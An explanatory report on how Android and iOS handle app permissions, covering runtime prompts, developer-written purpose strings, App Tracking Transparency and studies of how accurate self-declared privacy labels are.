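The second row is the fairest comparison. These 12,000 apps had the same kind of unusual requests, but their developers didn't receive the report containing the warning. The difference of 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the warning's effect than the full 59%. It may still be too high, because Google didn't assign the warnings at random, and developers who receive test reports may be more careful than those who don't.

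The developers also removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had warned them about. The figure was 65% for the permission to list the accounts on a phone, but 7% for the camera. Most of the permissions they removed weren't mentioned in the warning. Peddinti and colleagues think the warning prompted developers to review the whole list again, which is plausible, though some of these removals would have happened without it.

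Comparing an app with its peers can't detect unnecessary permission requests that many developers make. If 5% of flashlight apps requested the contact list, none would get a warning for it, because 5% is above the threshold.

### Restrictions on text messages and call logs

Google stopped leaving access to text messages and call logs up to developers. In October 2018, Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced that only a user's default texting app could access text messages, and only the default calling app could access the call log. Google would begin enforcing these rules after 90 days.

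In January 2019 Google began removing apps that still requested SMS or call log permissions if their developers hadn't submitted a form justifying them. According to *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019), reviewers considered whether an average user would understand why the app needed the data, how important the permission was to the app's main function, and whether a narrower alternative existed. There often was a narrower alternative. An app that read text messages only to verify the user's phone number could use a dedicated function, and an app that sent texts only to share content could open the user's messaging app with the message already written.

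The reported effect was much larger than the warning's. Ahn (2020), in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, wrote that 98% fewer apps accessed text-message and call-log data, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their core function. This is Google's own figure, and Ahn doesn't give the number of apps or the dates he compared. But a large drop is easy to believe, because developers who kept the permission without approval would lose their place in the store.

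Akanji and colleagues offer some outside support. In their data, which also cover other app stores, silent additions of text-message and call-log permissions fell by 80% between 2017 and 2020. The policy may not be the only cause, since Android 9 also moved the call-log permissions into their own group in 2018, which made them harder to add silently.

XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* reported that the restrictions also forced some apps to abandon useful features. They affected Tasker, which automates tasks on a phone and had a real use for the permissions although it wasn't a default messaging app. Google added task automation to its list of exceptions in January 2019 and approved Tasker. When permissions are granted by purpose, people have to review the cases the rule doesn't cover. Bankhead wrote that tens of thousands of developers had already changed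 their apps or sent in a form.

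## Android's move to permission prompts during use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, stopped asking users to accept a list of dangerous permissions at installation and made apps request them while running. Users could install a map app without agreeing to anything and decide about location when the app first requested it. Google's *Android 6.0 Testing Guide* says the change gives users finer control over each app and a better idea of why it requests a permission. Felt and colleagues had doubted that any dialog at installation could work well, because users lack context at that point.

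The developer still lists each permission in the manifest. Before using the microphone, for example, an app has to check whether it has permission and call `requestPermissions` if it doesn't. Android then draws the dialog itself, so the app can't change the question. From the second request on, the dialog offers a "Don't ask again" option (Lake, 2015, *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*). Users can revoke a permission in the settings at any time, so an app has to repeat the check before each use.

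Android lets developers decide when their apps ask for permissions. Google published guidelines on good timing, but a developer can still show every prompt at the first launch, so that users go through the old installation list as a series of dialogs.

Android 6.0 still grants normal permissions at installation without a prompt, according to a Packt guide to that version. Internet access is one of them, although the old installation list had included a warning about it. An app therefore needs the user's approval to read the contact list, but not to send the contacts to a server.

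### Apps that targeted an older version

Developers give every Android app a target API level, a number that identifies the version of Android they built it for. This lets old apps keep working on new phones. The number for Android 6.0 is 23, and Lake explains that the new prompts appeared only if the app targeted level 23 and the phone ran Android 6.0 or later. On the same phone, an app that targeted level 22 still showed the old permission list at installation and received every permission on it.

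According to CommonsWare's *Android 6.0's Runtime Permissions System* (2016), users of these older apps could at least revoke dangerous permissions in the settings, and Android would then give the app bogus results. But they had to know about the setting and find it.

Developers chose the target level, so they could avoid the prompts by keeping an old one. Some malware targeted level 22 for this reason, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for Android 14.

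Google Play closed this route in stages. Cunningham (2017), in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, announced a minimum target level in advance. The deadlines were August 2018 for new apps and November 2018 for updates to existing ones, according to Android Central's *Changes to Google Play Store will require apps to be optimized*. XDA Developers' *Your new app on the Play Store must target API level 26* (2018) reported the minimum as level 26, or Android 8.0. More than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018, according to Google figures quoted by VentureBeat (2019), though some would have done so without a deadline. Google planned to raise the minimum every year, but apps that no longer received updates could keep their old target.

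The store's rule didn't apply to apps from other sources, but in 2023 Android 14 began refusing to install any app that targets an API level below 23. Bayton, which publishes guidance on managing Android devices, notes that Android 15 raised the limit to 24, Android 16 left it there, and apps already on a phone aren't affected. Malware from outside the store could therefore avoid the runtime prompts for about eight years, although users would still have seen the old permission list when they installed it.

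### What apps did with their permissions

A user typically answers a runtime prompt once, and the answer also covers later uses. Whether one answer is enough depends on how often apps use the permission and whether the user can tell when they do. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured both in *Android Permissions Remystified*, shortly before Android 6.0 came out. They modified Android 4.1 to log permission checks and gave phones running it to people recruited in October 2014 through a Craigslist advertisement that didn't mention security or privacy. Thirty-six people used the phones as their main phones for a week.

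The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75.1% of these, the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of all requests, and for another 15.1% the app was running in the background without a notification or sound.

Many of the requests were innocuous. The most common was for the state of the network connection, which Facebook's app checked almost five times a second at its fastest. The researchers therefore looked separately at 12 permissions that a 2012 proposal had singled out for runtime prompts, covering location, text messages and browser history. Apps obtained this data about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. About nine in ten of these cases involved location, and 77% of them happened out of the user's sight.

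Android showed an icon when an app used GPS. But apps mostly got the location in other ways, such as from nearby Wi-Fi networks, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of the 12 permissions, and asked whether they would have prevented it. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, the participant didn't think the app needed the data. One, for example, couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. In about a third of the 149, the participant considered the data private.

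Participants wanted to block 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from apps they could. This is a good argument against asking only once. Someone who shares their location with a weather app while checking the forecast may not want it to track them all night, but the phone doesn't ask again. Wijesekera and colleagues rejected prompts on first use for this reason, although Android 6.0 adopted them. They suggested that the phone should learn each user's preferences and ask only about requests the user would probably find unexpected. They later tested such a system with 131 people. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues report in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* that it matched people's preferences far better than asking on first use did.

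The figure of 35% needs some care. Participants gave these answers afterwards, when blocking a request cost them nothing, and they often didn't know what the app had been doing. Before the researchers told them which permission was involved, they tried to pick it from five options. They were right in 24% of the cases they wanted to block and 44% of those they would have allowed, where guessing would give 20%. (The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.)

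### How people answered real prompts

Bonné and colleagues published their study in 2017, after the new prompts had reached enough phones to study real decisions. They recruited 193 people in the US, 157 of whom kept a research app on their own phones for the full six weeks. The app recorded each permission decision and often asked participants for their reasons right afterwards. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions.

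| | Wijesekera and colleagues | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 157 | 1,719 |
| Length | One week | Six weeks | 30 days |
| What people decided | Whether they would have blocked a past request | Whether to allow a real one | Whether to allow a real one |
| Decisions | 423 | 2,676 | 36,152 |
| Share refused | 35% | 16% | 16.7% |

Bonné and colleagues cautiously suggest that people may have become more comfortable granting permissions, since the denial rate they measured was about half the share of requests that participants had wanted to block in 2014. But the difference in method alone could explain the gap. A real prompt often appears when the user is trying to do something, and a denial may get in the way. Wijesekera and colleagues also asked about repeated use of a permission, including use in the background, while the prompts cover only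 the first request.

The 16% and 16.7% figures also agree less closely than they appear to, because the later study's average rate was 12% in the US and 25% in Argentina, while Bonné and colleagues studied only people in the US. Rates varied by permission too, from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone.

Participants mostly gave sensible reasons for granting or denying permissions. In the 2017 study, where they could select several reasons, they chose each of these for about 40% of denials: the app shouldn't need the permission, the app would probably work without it, and they could grant it later. For 68% of grants, they said they wanted to use a feature that required the permission. They said they wanted the prompt to go away for 10% of grants and 13% of denials, so habituation doesn't seem to have driven most decisions, though people may not notice or admit it.

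Cao and colleagues also asked people, right after some of their decisions, whether they had expected the request. People had denied 26.9% of the requests they called unexpected and 12.2% of those they called expected. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for country, type of permission and other factors.

The question came after the decision, so someone who had just denied a request may have called it unexpected to justify the answer. To avoid this problem, the researchers had also asked some people at installation which permissions they thought an app would need. The difference was much smaller by this measure, with denial rates of 14.2% for unexpected requests and 10.2% for expected ones. But people were bad at predicting requests at installation, and some learned more about the app before the prompt appeared, so this measure may understate the difference. By either measure,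 people granted most of the requests they hadn't expected.

The study's result on explanations is weaker. Some apps show their own message about why they need a permission before Android's prompt appears. People denied 7.1% of requests that came with such a message and 15.4% of those without one. However, many of these messages have a "Not now" button, and an app may skip the Android prompt if the user presses it, so the denial rate omits that refusal. The researchers found 540 such refusals. Counting each one as a denial would raise the rate for explained requests to roughly 28%. That is probably too high, because the same person may have dismissed a message several times, but the apparent benefit of explanations is still in doubt. Experiments on the reasons developers give in iOS prompts provide better evidence.

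### What denial rates say about understanding

The 2012 laboratory study by Felt and colleagues could measure comprehension because its questions had right answers, such as whether an app could send text messages. Responses to a permission prompt can't be scored this way, since the choice depends on what the user wants from the app and how much they mind sharing the data. A denial rate of 16% could come from careful people using well-behaved apps, or from people who allow nearly everything without reading the prompt.

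People deny unexpected permission requests more often than expected ones, which suggests that not everyone taps "Allow" automatically. But someone can notice that a request is odd without knowing what the permission covers.

Bonné and colleagues found signs of such misunderstandings. In 10% of cases, people said right after granting a permission that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how comfortable people would be with particular apps having particular data, without mentioning that those apps already had access to it. In 29% of cases, people answered "not at all comfortable".

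The final survey also covered permissions from before the study and worded the question differently, so people hadn't necessarily changed their minds. For storage, the survey asked about an app seeing the user's pictures. The researchers suspect that many people thought "storage" meant letting the app save its own files. Of the four permissions in the survey, storage caused the most discomfort, yet people denied the microphone almost twice as often as storage. If the researchers are right, the misleading name partly explains the low denial rate for storage.

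People who understand permissions well can also deny few requests. In the later study, 29% of the 1,027 people who had made more than ten decisions scored high on a privacy questionnaire but denied fewer requests than average. Cao and colleagues suggest that these people choose their apps carefully and so have little to deny. In support, they report that people with high privacy scores expected 75% of requests, compared with 69% for people with low scores. The difference is small, and the 75% figure includes people with high scores who denied many requests.

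The participants may not have been typical either. All of them had agreed to let a research app monitor their phones, and Cao and colleagues excluded 2,207 people who joined but left before the 30 days ended. People more protective of their data than these participants may deny more than 16% of requests.

### Narrower answers for location

Android 6.0 users who let an app use their location had to allow it at all times. Android 10 added the option to allow location only while the app is in use, which addressed part of Wijesekera and colleagues' objection. About 11% of participants in Cao and colleagues' study had Android 10, and they chose this option for two-thirds of the location permissions they granted. They denied location about as often as participants with older versions did (17% versus 15%). The new option therefore seems to have replaced full grants rather than denials, which suggests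 that many people had been giving apps more access than they wanted to.

For 24% of the grants the researchers asked about, participants said they would have preferred to grant the permission temporarily. Android 11 introduced one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. It also began automatically revoking permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for a few months.

Users can also choose whether to share their precise or approximate location, and whether to allow access once, while using the app, or not at all (Malwarebytes, *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts*, 2026). The prompt began as a yes-or-no question and came to have five possible answers. Clifford and Rulhania concede in *Redefining Location Privacy* (2026) that this is one of the more complex dialogs for users, and Android 17 redesigns it to make the two levels of precision easier to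 tell apart.

Approximate location used to mean a 2 km wide square on a fixed grid. In the countryside, such a square may contain only a handful of people, so it can reveal a lot about where someone is. Google's newer method makes the area larger where fewer people live. Clifford and Rulhania present it as part of Android 17, though Android Authority had already found it in Android 16, the 2025 release.

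Android 17, which reached Pixel phones first in 2026, also has a location button that developers can put inside their apps. A user who wants to find a nearby shop taps the button, and the app gets the user's precise location for that session. Developers can change the button's colors and shape and choose from a fixed set of labels, but they can't change the location icon. On older phones, the same button opens the usual prompt.

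The new version also shows an indicator in the status bar when an app uses the device's location, and tapping it shows which apps have done so recently. Clifford and Rulhania write that the indicator appears whenever a non-system app accesses the location, but the Android Open Source Project's release notes describe it only for foreground access. If it appears only then, it misses the background access that Wijesekera and colleagues' participants most wanted to block.

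### Pickers

A picker removes the need for a permission prompt. When someone wants to send a photo in a messaging app, for example, the app opens Android's picker, which shows the user's photos and gives the app only the ones they select. The app needs no permission because it has no access to the rest. The user also doesn't have to work out what a word like "storage" covers, because they can see the items they are about to share.

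Google introduced a photo picker with Android 13 in 2022, according to Heise's *Android 17 gets new contact selection for more data protection*. In Android 14, Google let users share only some of their photos and videos when an app asked for permission to see them all. Until Android 17, however, an app that requested the contact list got either all of it or none.

The contact picker in Android 17 can also limit which details an app receives. In Android Authority's example, an app that asks only for phone numbers doesn't get the rest of the contact's record. Apps that already use Android's older request for choosing a contact get the new picker automatically once they target Android 17.

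When news of the contact picker came out in November 2025, Privacy Guides' *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature* (2025) pointed out that developers did not have to use it, so an app could still request the whole contact list. The site compared the picker unfavorably with a feature of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, that lets users limit any existing app to chosen contacts without its developer's cooperation.

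Google responded with a Play store rule that reserves `READ_CONTACTS` for apps that can't function without it. Manuel (2026) announced the rule in April in *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies*. Developers who want to keep the permission must explain in a form why the picker isn't enough. The policy takes effect on October 28, 2026, according to Google's *Preview* (2026). It also sets a similar condition for access to all photos and videos, and requires apps that need a precise location only for one-time actions to use the location button.

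The contacts rule applies to apps that target Android 17 or later, so a developer can put it off by targeting Android 16 until Google Play raises its minimum. The rule also doesn't cover apps from outside Google Play. The picker limits what an app receives through it, but the store's reviewers decide whether an app has to use it. GrapheneOS leaves that decision to the user.

### When a grant is no longer enough

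Apps that target Android 17 also need a runtime permission to contact other devices on the local network, such as a smart TV, which apps could previously do without asking. Google's *Behavior changes* for apps targeting Android 17 explains that malicious apps had been able to use local network access to track people. The restriction was optional in Android 16. Developers can avoid the prompt by using a device picker.

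However, the new permission belongs to the existing "nearby devices" group, and users who have already granted another permission in that group don't get a prompt. Someone who once let an app connect to Bluetooth headphones may therefore have also given it access to their home network. This is the same kind of silent expansion that Akanji and colleagues found.

Google states that Android 17 limits access to some text messages even when the user has granted the SMS permission. Many services text a one-time code to confirm a login, and a malicious app that can read the message can steal the code. Most apps that target Android 17 must now wait three hours before they can read a message containing such a code, though the default messaging app and a few others are exempt. The code will usually expire within that time, so the delay protects even users who granted the permission without understanding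 it.

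## iOS prompts and developers' stated reasons

The iPhone asked people for permission while they were using an app years before Android did. In *How to Ask for Permission* (2012), Felt, Egelman and colleagues compared the two systems just before Apple expanded its prompts. Android had 124 permissions it could show at installation, while iOS asked only about location and notifications. As Wijesekera and colleagues point out, iOS prompted only at first use, so their objection to asking once also applies to iOS.

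### Why iOS had no list at installation

Apple has reviewed apps since the App Store opened in 2008, which Google at first didn't do for its own store. iOS also ran every app in a sandbox, with much the same limits for all outside developers. An app couldn't read another app's files or silently send a text message, whatever its developer declared, so Apple had little to ask users' permission for.

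For text messages, iOS used a review screen instead of a permission. An app could write the message and choose the recipient, but iOS then showed the user an editable preview and sent the message only when they pressed the button. iPhone owners therefore didn't need to know whether an app could send texts secretly, a question most Android users in the 2012 laboratory study got wrong.

This approach doesn't suit apps that need permission in advance. Felt and colleagues give the example of a security app that deletes the messages on a stolen phone, whose owner isn't there to approve anything.

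The sandbox also had a large gap, because every app could use anything it allowed without asking the user. Until 2012 this included the contact list. In February of that year, apps that Apple's reviewers had approved caused an uproar by uploading people's address books. Apple promised to require explicit approval in future, and 9to5Mac quotes the release notes that introduced the requirement. iOS 6 added prompts for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos, and let users switch access off later in the settings.

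### Entitlements

Apple itself controls some capabilities, such as reading health data, through entitlements, which are rights signed into an app. The developer lists the entitlements when building the app, and the list becomes part of the app's digital signature, so adding to it later breaks the signature. iOS won't run an app that claims an entitlement Apple hasn't authorized for it.

Many entitlements are open to any registered developer, but developers have to apply to Apple for some. One of these lets an app send critical alerts, which make a sound even when the phone is muted. An app with an entitlement may still need the user's consent. For example, a fitness app with the health entitlement has to ask each user before it can read their health data.

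### Purpose strings

iOS 6 also gave developers space in the system's prompt to explain a request. This explanation is called a purpose string, and the developer writes it in `Info.plist`, the iOS counterpart of Android's manifest:

```xml
<key>NSCameraUsageDescription</key>
<string>The camera is used to scan your documents.</string>
```

When the app first tries to use the camera, iOS shows its standard question with this sentence below it. The developer can't change the question or the buttons.

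Purpose strings were optional at first. Since iOS 10, released in 2016, an app that tries to use the camera, microphone or contacts without a purpose string crashes instead of showing a prompt. Apple also rejects apps with missing strings at upload.

iOS can check that a reason is there, but not that it is true. An app that scans documents and an app that secretly photographs the room call the same camera functions, and iOS can't see what the developer later does with the pictures. Apple's reviewers can object to a reason that is vague or implausible. Among the samples in *Requesting Permission*, an unofficial copy of Apple's design guidelines, is one for an app that records people at night to detect snoring. That is specific enough for a reviewer to compare with the app, unlike another sample that mentions only "a better experience".

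A purpose string is therefore only a declaration, like an MCP tool annotation, but it accompanies a permission that iOS enforces. A false reason may lead the user to agree to something they would have refused, but an app without permission still can't use the camera.

### Approval with and without a reason

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, tested whether purpose strings changed people's answers. They showed people screenshots of iOS prompts with and without a purpose string. The 568 participants in this comparison approved 74% of the requests that gave a reason and 66% of those that didn't, a statistically significant difference. These figures come from Xu's lecture slides about the study, in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*.

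To test whether the content of purpose strings mattered, the researchers invented an app called Party Planner and showed its prompt with one of 14 strings. People rated some strings better than others, but approval rates didn't differ significantly between them. Xu concludes that people usually don't care about the content or don't understand it. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because with several hundred participants and 14 strings, only about 40 or 50 people would have seen each one, so the test could have missed all but large differences. Participants also weren't sharing real data.

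Few developers used purpose strings while they were optional. Of 4,400 free apps, about 80% requested access to protected data, and only 19% of those gave a reason. The researchers also surveyed 30 iOS developers, of whom 17 said they knew about purpose strings and seven had used them. In the slides, Xu blames Apple's poor documentation. Poor documentation was also one of the causes of overprivilege on Android.

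### Timing and reasons together

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested the timing of requests and the effect of reasons in the same experiment. They gave 473 US participants interactive mockups of Android apps and a goal for each, such as holding a conference call. Each participant tried four apps, one for each combination in the table below. The reason appeared in a separate message just before the system's prompt, rather than inside the prompt as on iOS.

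| When the app asked | Granted without a reason | Granted with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| When it opened | 74% | about 89% |
| When the user needed the feature | about 81% | 92% |

Elbitar and colleagues report the 74% and 92% figures, and the other two follow from their estimated effects. Giving a reason raised approval more than good timing did. Participants were responding to mockups, so the differences between the approval rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

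Stated reasons also made people feel better informed, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the app asked for permission on opening. The gain was only about 0.3 points when the app asked at the relevant moment, presumably because the reason was already clear from the situation.

However, this scale measured whether people agreed with statements such as "I made a well-informed choice", not whether they understood the reason. When the researchers asked what the reason had been, 49% of the answers were at least partly right and 45% were unrelated to it. The effects of timing and reasons persisted among people who had recalled at least one reason, so inattention doesn't account for them.

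Only 57% of people correctly identified the developer as the author of the reason, while 37% thought it came from the operating system. This confusion could be a bigger problem on iOS, where the developer's sentence appears inside Apple's prompt and may look as if Apple had checked it. Elbitar and colleagues recommend labeling the reason as written by the app's developer.

### Do reasons inform people or persuade them?

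If reasons inform people, approval should rise for requests that make sense and fall for those that don't. The 2021 experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers had examined each app and written a sensible reason for it. Higher approval may have been a good outcome there, since participants said they understood better why the app needed access.

In a later, less reassuring experiment, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025, *The Power of Words*) showed each of 960 people four permission requests drawn from 320 different wordings. Some wordings gave a specific feature as the reason, such as scanning documents, while others gave only the general reason that the app needed access to work correctly. People felt slightly better informed when given a specific reason, but they weren't significantly more likely to grant the permission.

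A promise that the app wouldn't collect personal data or send it outside the phone did raise approval. The plainest wording raised it from roughly 64% to an estimated 72%. Participants had no way to check the promise. A sentence referring them to a privacy policy, without linking to it, also made them feel better informed.

Reasons seem to do some of both, but the most persuasive addition in this experiment was a promise that a dishonest developer could easily copy. The researchers acknowledge this risk and want app reviewers to verify such promises. Users may not catch a bad request by themselves. In the randomized experiment in *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), most people allowed even a wallpaper app to use their location. The field data from Cao and colleagues don't settle the matter, because the data may be missing many refusals.

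### App Tracking Transparency

People answer very differently when an app asks to track them. Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency system has required apps to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, iOS withholds the advertising identifier, a number unique to the device that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Apps previously received this number unless the user had turned it off in a little-known setting.

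*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) cites early estimates that put the refusal rate between 60% and 95%. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of US iOS users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. By comparison, people in the Android field studies refused about 16% of permission requests.

The difference probably has a lot to do with what people lose by refusing. Someone who denies a video app access to the camera can't make video calls, but Apple forbids developers to reserve features or rewards for people who accept tracking.

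Many developers tried to persuade users to allow tracking. In *ATTention Please!*, Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues examined the tracking prompts of 4,000 apps and found that 59% had a purpose string that misled users, offered an incentive, used confusing terms or left out the purpose. Apple's guidelines prohibit these practices, but iOS doesn't enforce the guidelines.

The same researchers showed 114 iPhone users a prompt with either one of these kinds of string or an acceptable one. Every group leaned strongly toward refusing, with average scores of 4.4 to 4.7 on a scale where 5 meant most likely to refuse. Each group had only about 23 people, so wording may have had a modest effect that the researchers couldn't detect. Wording did affect beliefs, as people who saw an incentive thought a reward was more likely if they accepted.

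When a user refuses tracking, iOS automatically withholds only the advertising identifier, but participants thought a refusal would protect their email address, location and other data from use in tracking.

### Tracking after a refusal

The button for refusing is accurately labeled "Ask App Not to Track". Apple's rules forbid apps from tracking users who refuse. They also forbid fingerprinting, or recognizing a device from a combination of details such as its model, language and software version. But iOS lets apps read many of these details for ordinary purposes, so the fingerprinting ban depends on developers obeying it and on Apple catching those who don't.

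Kollnig and colleagues tested both parts on 1,759 apps from the UK App Store. They compared a version of each app from before iOS 14 with one updated for the new rules, ran each for 30 seconds without touching it, and recorded the data it sent. For the newer versions, they set the phone to refuse all tracking.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
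| Average number of tracking libraries | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The enforced part worked completely in this test. The rest of the table is harder to interpret. An app can contain a tracking library without activating it, and a developer may need the phone's model to investigate crashes. Google's reorganization of its services probably accounts for some of the additional domains. These figures show that companies could still collect data usable for fingerprinting, but not how many used it that way.

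The researchers observed nine apps sending device details to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng's server returned an identifier that could link the same user across different apps. iOS couldn't block this by withholding its own identifier, because Umeng calculated the new one on its server.

The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others had started encrypting the exchange, so the researchers could no longer read it, though the messages were about the same size as before. They didn't see the behavior in about ten apps on iOS 15, but Apple gave them no details that would confirm a fix.

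Newer evidence is mostly indirect. *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness* (2026) surveyed Android developers and found that those who knew fingerprinting well were less likely than others to rate Apple above Android on privacy. The paper suggests this is because they know how fingerprinting gets around tracking controls, but the survey measured opinions, not tracking.

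Apple's definition of tracking covers combining an app's data with data from other companies for advertising, and sharing data with data brokers. It doesn't cover a company combining data from its own apps, which leaves a gap even when everyone complies. Kollnig and colleagues argue that this favors large companies, including Apple, which has its own advertising business.

### The wording of Apple's own question

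Regulators have objected that Apple's prompt also tries to persuade people. According to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026), Germany's competition authority found that Apple's own apps had more favorable consent prompts than other developers' apps. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that the tracking prompt has the option to refuse as its top button, while Apple's prompt for its own advertising has the option to turn off personalized ads at the bottom.

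In August 2026 Apple agreed that in Germany it would remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", including the word "track", and give developers more room to explain why they want the data. Mendes (2026), in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*, reports that developers in the EU can choose a different system prompt from iOS 27.2 on. The new prompt fills the page, and apps may show it again a year after a refusal, according to Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*. If refusals then drop, it will be hard to tell whether people understand the request better or developers have become better at persuading them.

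## Privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

A privacy label, shown beside an app in an app store, is the developer's own statement of what data the app collects and why. It is the closest thing on a phone to an MCP tool annotation. The operating system doesn't enforce the label, so an app that declares no location collection can still upload the location of everyone who has granted it location permission. The main difference is that labels are for people choosing an app, while a host application may act on an annotation automatically, although MCP's trust rule warns against doing so for untrusted servers.

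The journalist Geoffrey Fowler checked a couple of dozen apps that had Apple's early privacy labels and found more than a dozen of the labels misleading or inaccurate, according to his column quoted in Tsai's *Misleading and Inaccurate iOS Privacy Labels*. A de-stressing app called Satisfying Slime Simulator had the best label Apple offers, but it secretly sent information to Facebook, Google and other companies, including a way to track his iPhone.

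### What Apple and Google ask developers

Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020 and requires one whenever a developer submits a new app or an update. The developer either declares that the app collects no data or fills in a form. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) explains that the form separates data used for tracking, data linked to the user's identity and data not linked to it. For linked and unlinked data, the developer must also choose from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. According to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the form covers 32 kinds of data, and Apple states that it hasn't verified the answers.

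Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. Under this definition, a compass app that uses the phone's location without uploading it does not collect location data. Developers must also declare what other companies' code inside their app collects.

Google's version, the Data safety section, appeared in April 2022, and developers had until July 20 to complete it. They declare separately which data an app collects and which it shares with third parties, and they describe security practices such as encryption.

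Google's exemptions are broad. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers don't have to declare data they process only "ephemerally". They can also leave out sharing with a company that processes the data on their behalf, and sharing that the user has agreed to inside the app. A developer can follow these rules exactly and still not mention data that goes to other companies.

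Many apps had no label long after the deadlines. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, found labels on only 46.8% of 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads in May 2023. The share rose considerably over the next year but still fell well short of Google's requirement, according to *KeyDroid* (2025). *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) reports that 70.1% of apps in Apple's store had labels by October 2022. Apple asks for a label only when a developer submits a new app or an update, so abandoned apps never need one.

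### What an app can access and what happens to the data

Privacy labels cover what happens to data after an app accesses it, whereas permissions cover only the access. When Google launched the Data safety section, it wrote that users wanted to know why an app collects their data and whether the developer shares it. Users can't learn either from a permission. A photo editor may have permission to read every picture on the phone and upload none of them, while a shopping app needs no permission to send its developer an address the user typed in.

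In July 2022 Google Play removed its list of each app's permissions and left users with the Data safety section, as 9to5Google's *Google Play Store ditches app permissions list for ‘Data safety’ section* (2022) reported. Google had generated the old list automatically from the app's manifest, so a developer could shorten it only by giving up a permission. The Data safety section contains whatever the developer enters.

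Google announced on July 21 that it would bring back the app permissions list in response to user feedback, and it had done so by August 31, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play restores the app permissions list*. To find the list, users have to open "About this app", scroll down and tap "See more". Google said the list represents an app's "ability to access specific data", according to Slashdot's *Google Play Store Is Bringing Back the App Permissions List* (2022).

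The permission list can't replace the privacy label, because it doesn't show whether any data leaves the phone. But users can roughly check the label against the list. Someone who sees "no data collected" on an app with permission to use their contacts, location and microphone has reason to question the label.

### How often labels are wrong

The most direct test of a label is to run the app and record what it sends. Koch and colleagues did this with iPhone apps, as did Xiao and colleagues, and Arkalakis and colleagues did it with Android apps. More recently, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

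Khandelwal and colleagues searched for advertising and analytics code in popular Android apps whose developers had declared that they shared no user data. In *See No Evil*, a report for Mozilla, Caltrider, Pınarbaşı and Stopper (2023) compared labels with the apps' privacy policies. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and Bello (2026) made the same comparison for far more apps, using a language model to read the policies.

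| Study | Apps | What the researchers compared labels with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 on iOS | Traffic during one minute without touching the app | 16% sent undeclared data |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iOS | Traffic and function calls during three minutes of automated use | 67% had a mismatch |
| Caltrider and colleagues | 40 on Android | Privacy policies | Nearly 80% had discrepancies |
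| Khandelwal and colleagues | 15,000 on Android with no declared sharing | Libraries in the app's code | 42% contained an advertising or analytics library |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 on Android | Data accessed or sent during automated use | 81% had a discrepancy |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 on Vision Pro | Traffic during 20 minutes of automated use | 58% had a faulty label, policy or privacy manifest |
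| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 on Android | Privacy policies | Over 90% had a mismatch |

Differences in method explain much of the spread from 16% to over 90%. The 16% is a minimum because nobody interacted with the apps during testing, and its denominator includes many apps that had no label to contradict. Among the roughly 1,000 apps with a label, the rate was about 27%, but most of these cases were fairly mild. Koch and colleagues had planted recognizable data on the phone, and the undeclared item that apps sent most often was the iOS version (209 apps). Only 35 apps sent an undeclared location.

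The 67% figure doesn't apply to the App Store as a whole, because Xiao and colleagues chose apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. Their tool also missed about 40% of the mismatches that people found by hand, often because it couldn't get past a login screen. The choice of apps raises the figure and the missed mismatches lower it, but it isn't clear which effect is larger.

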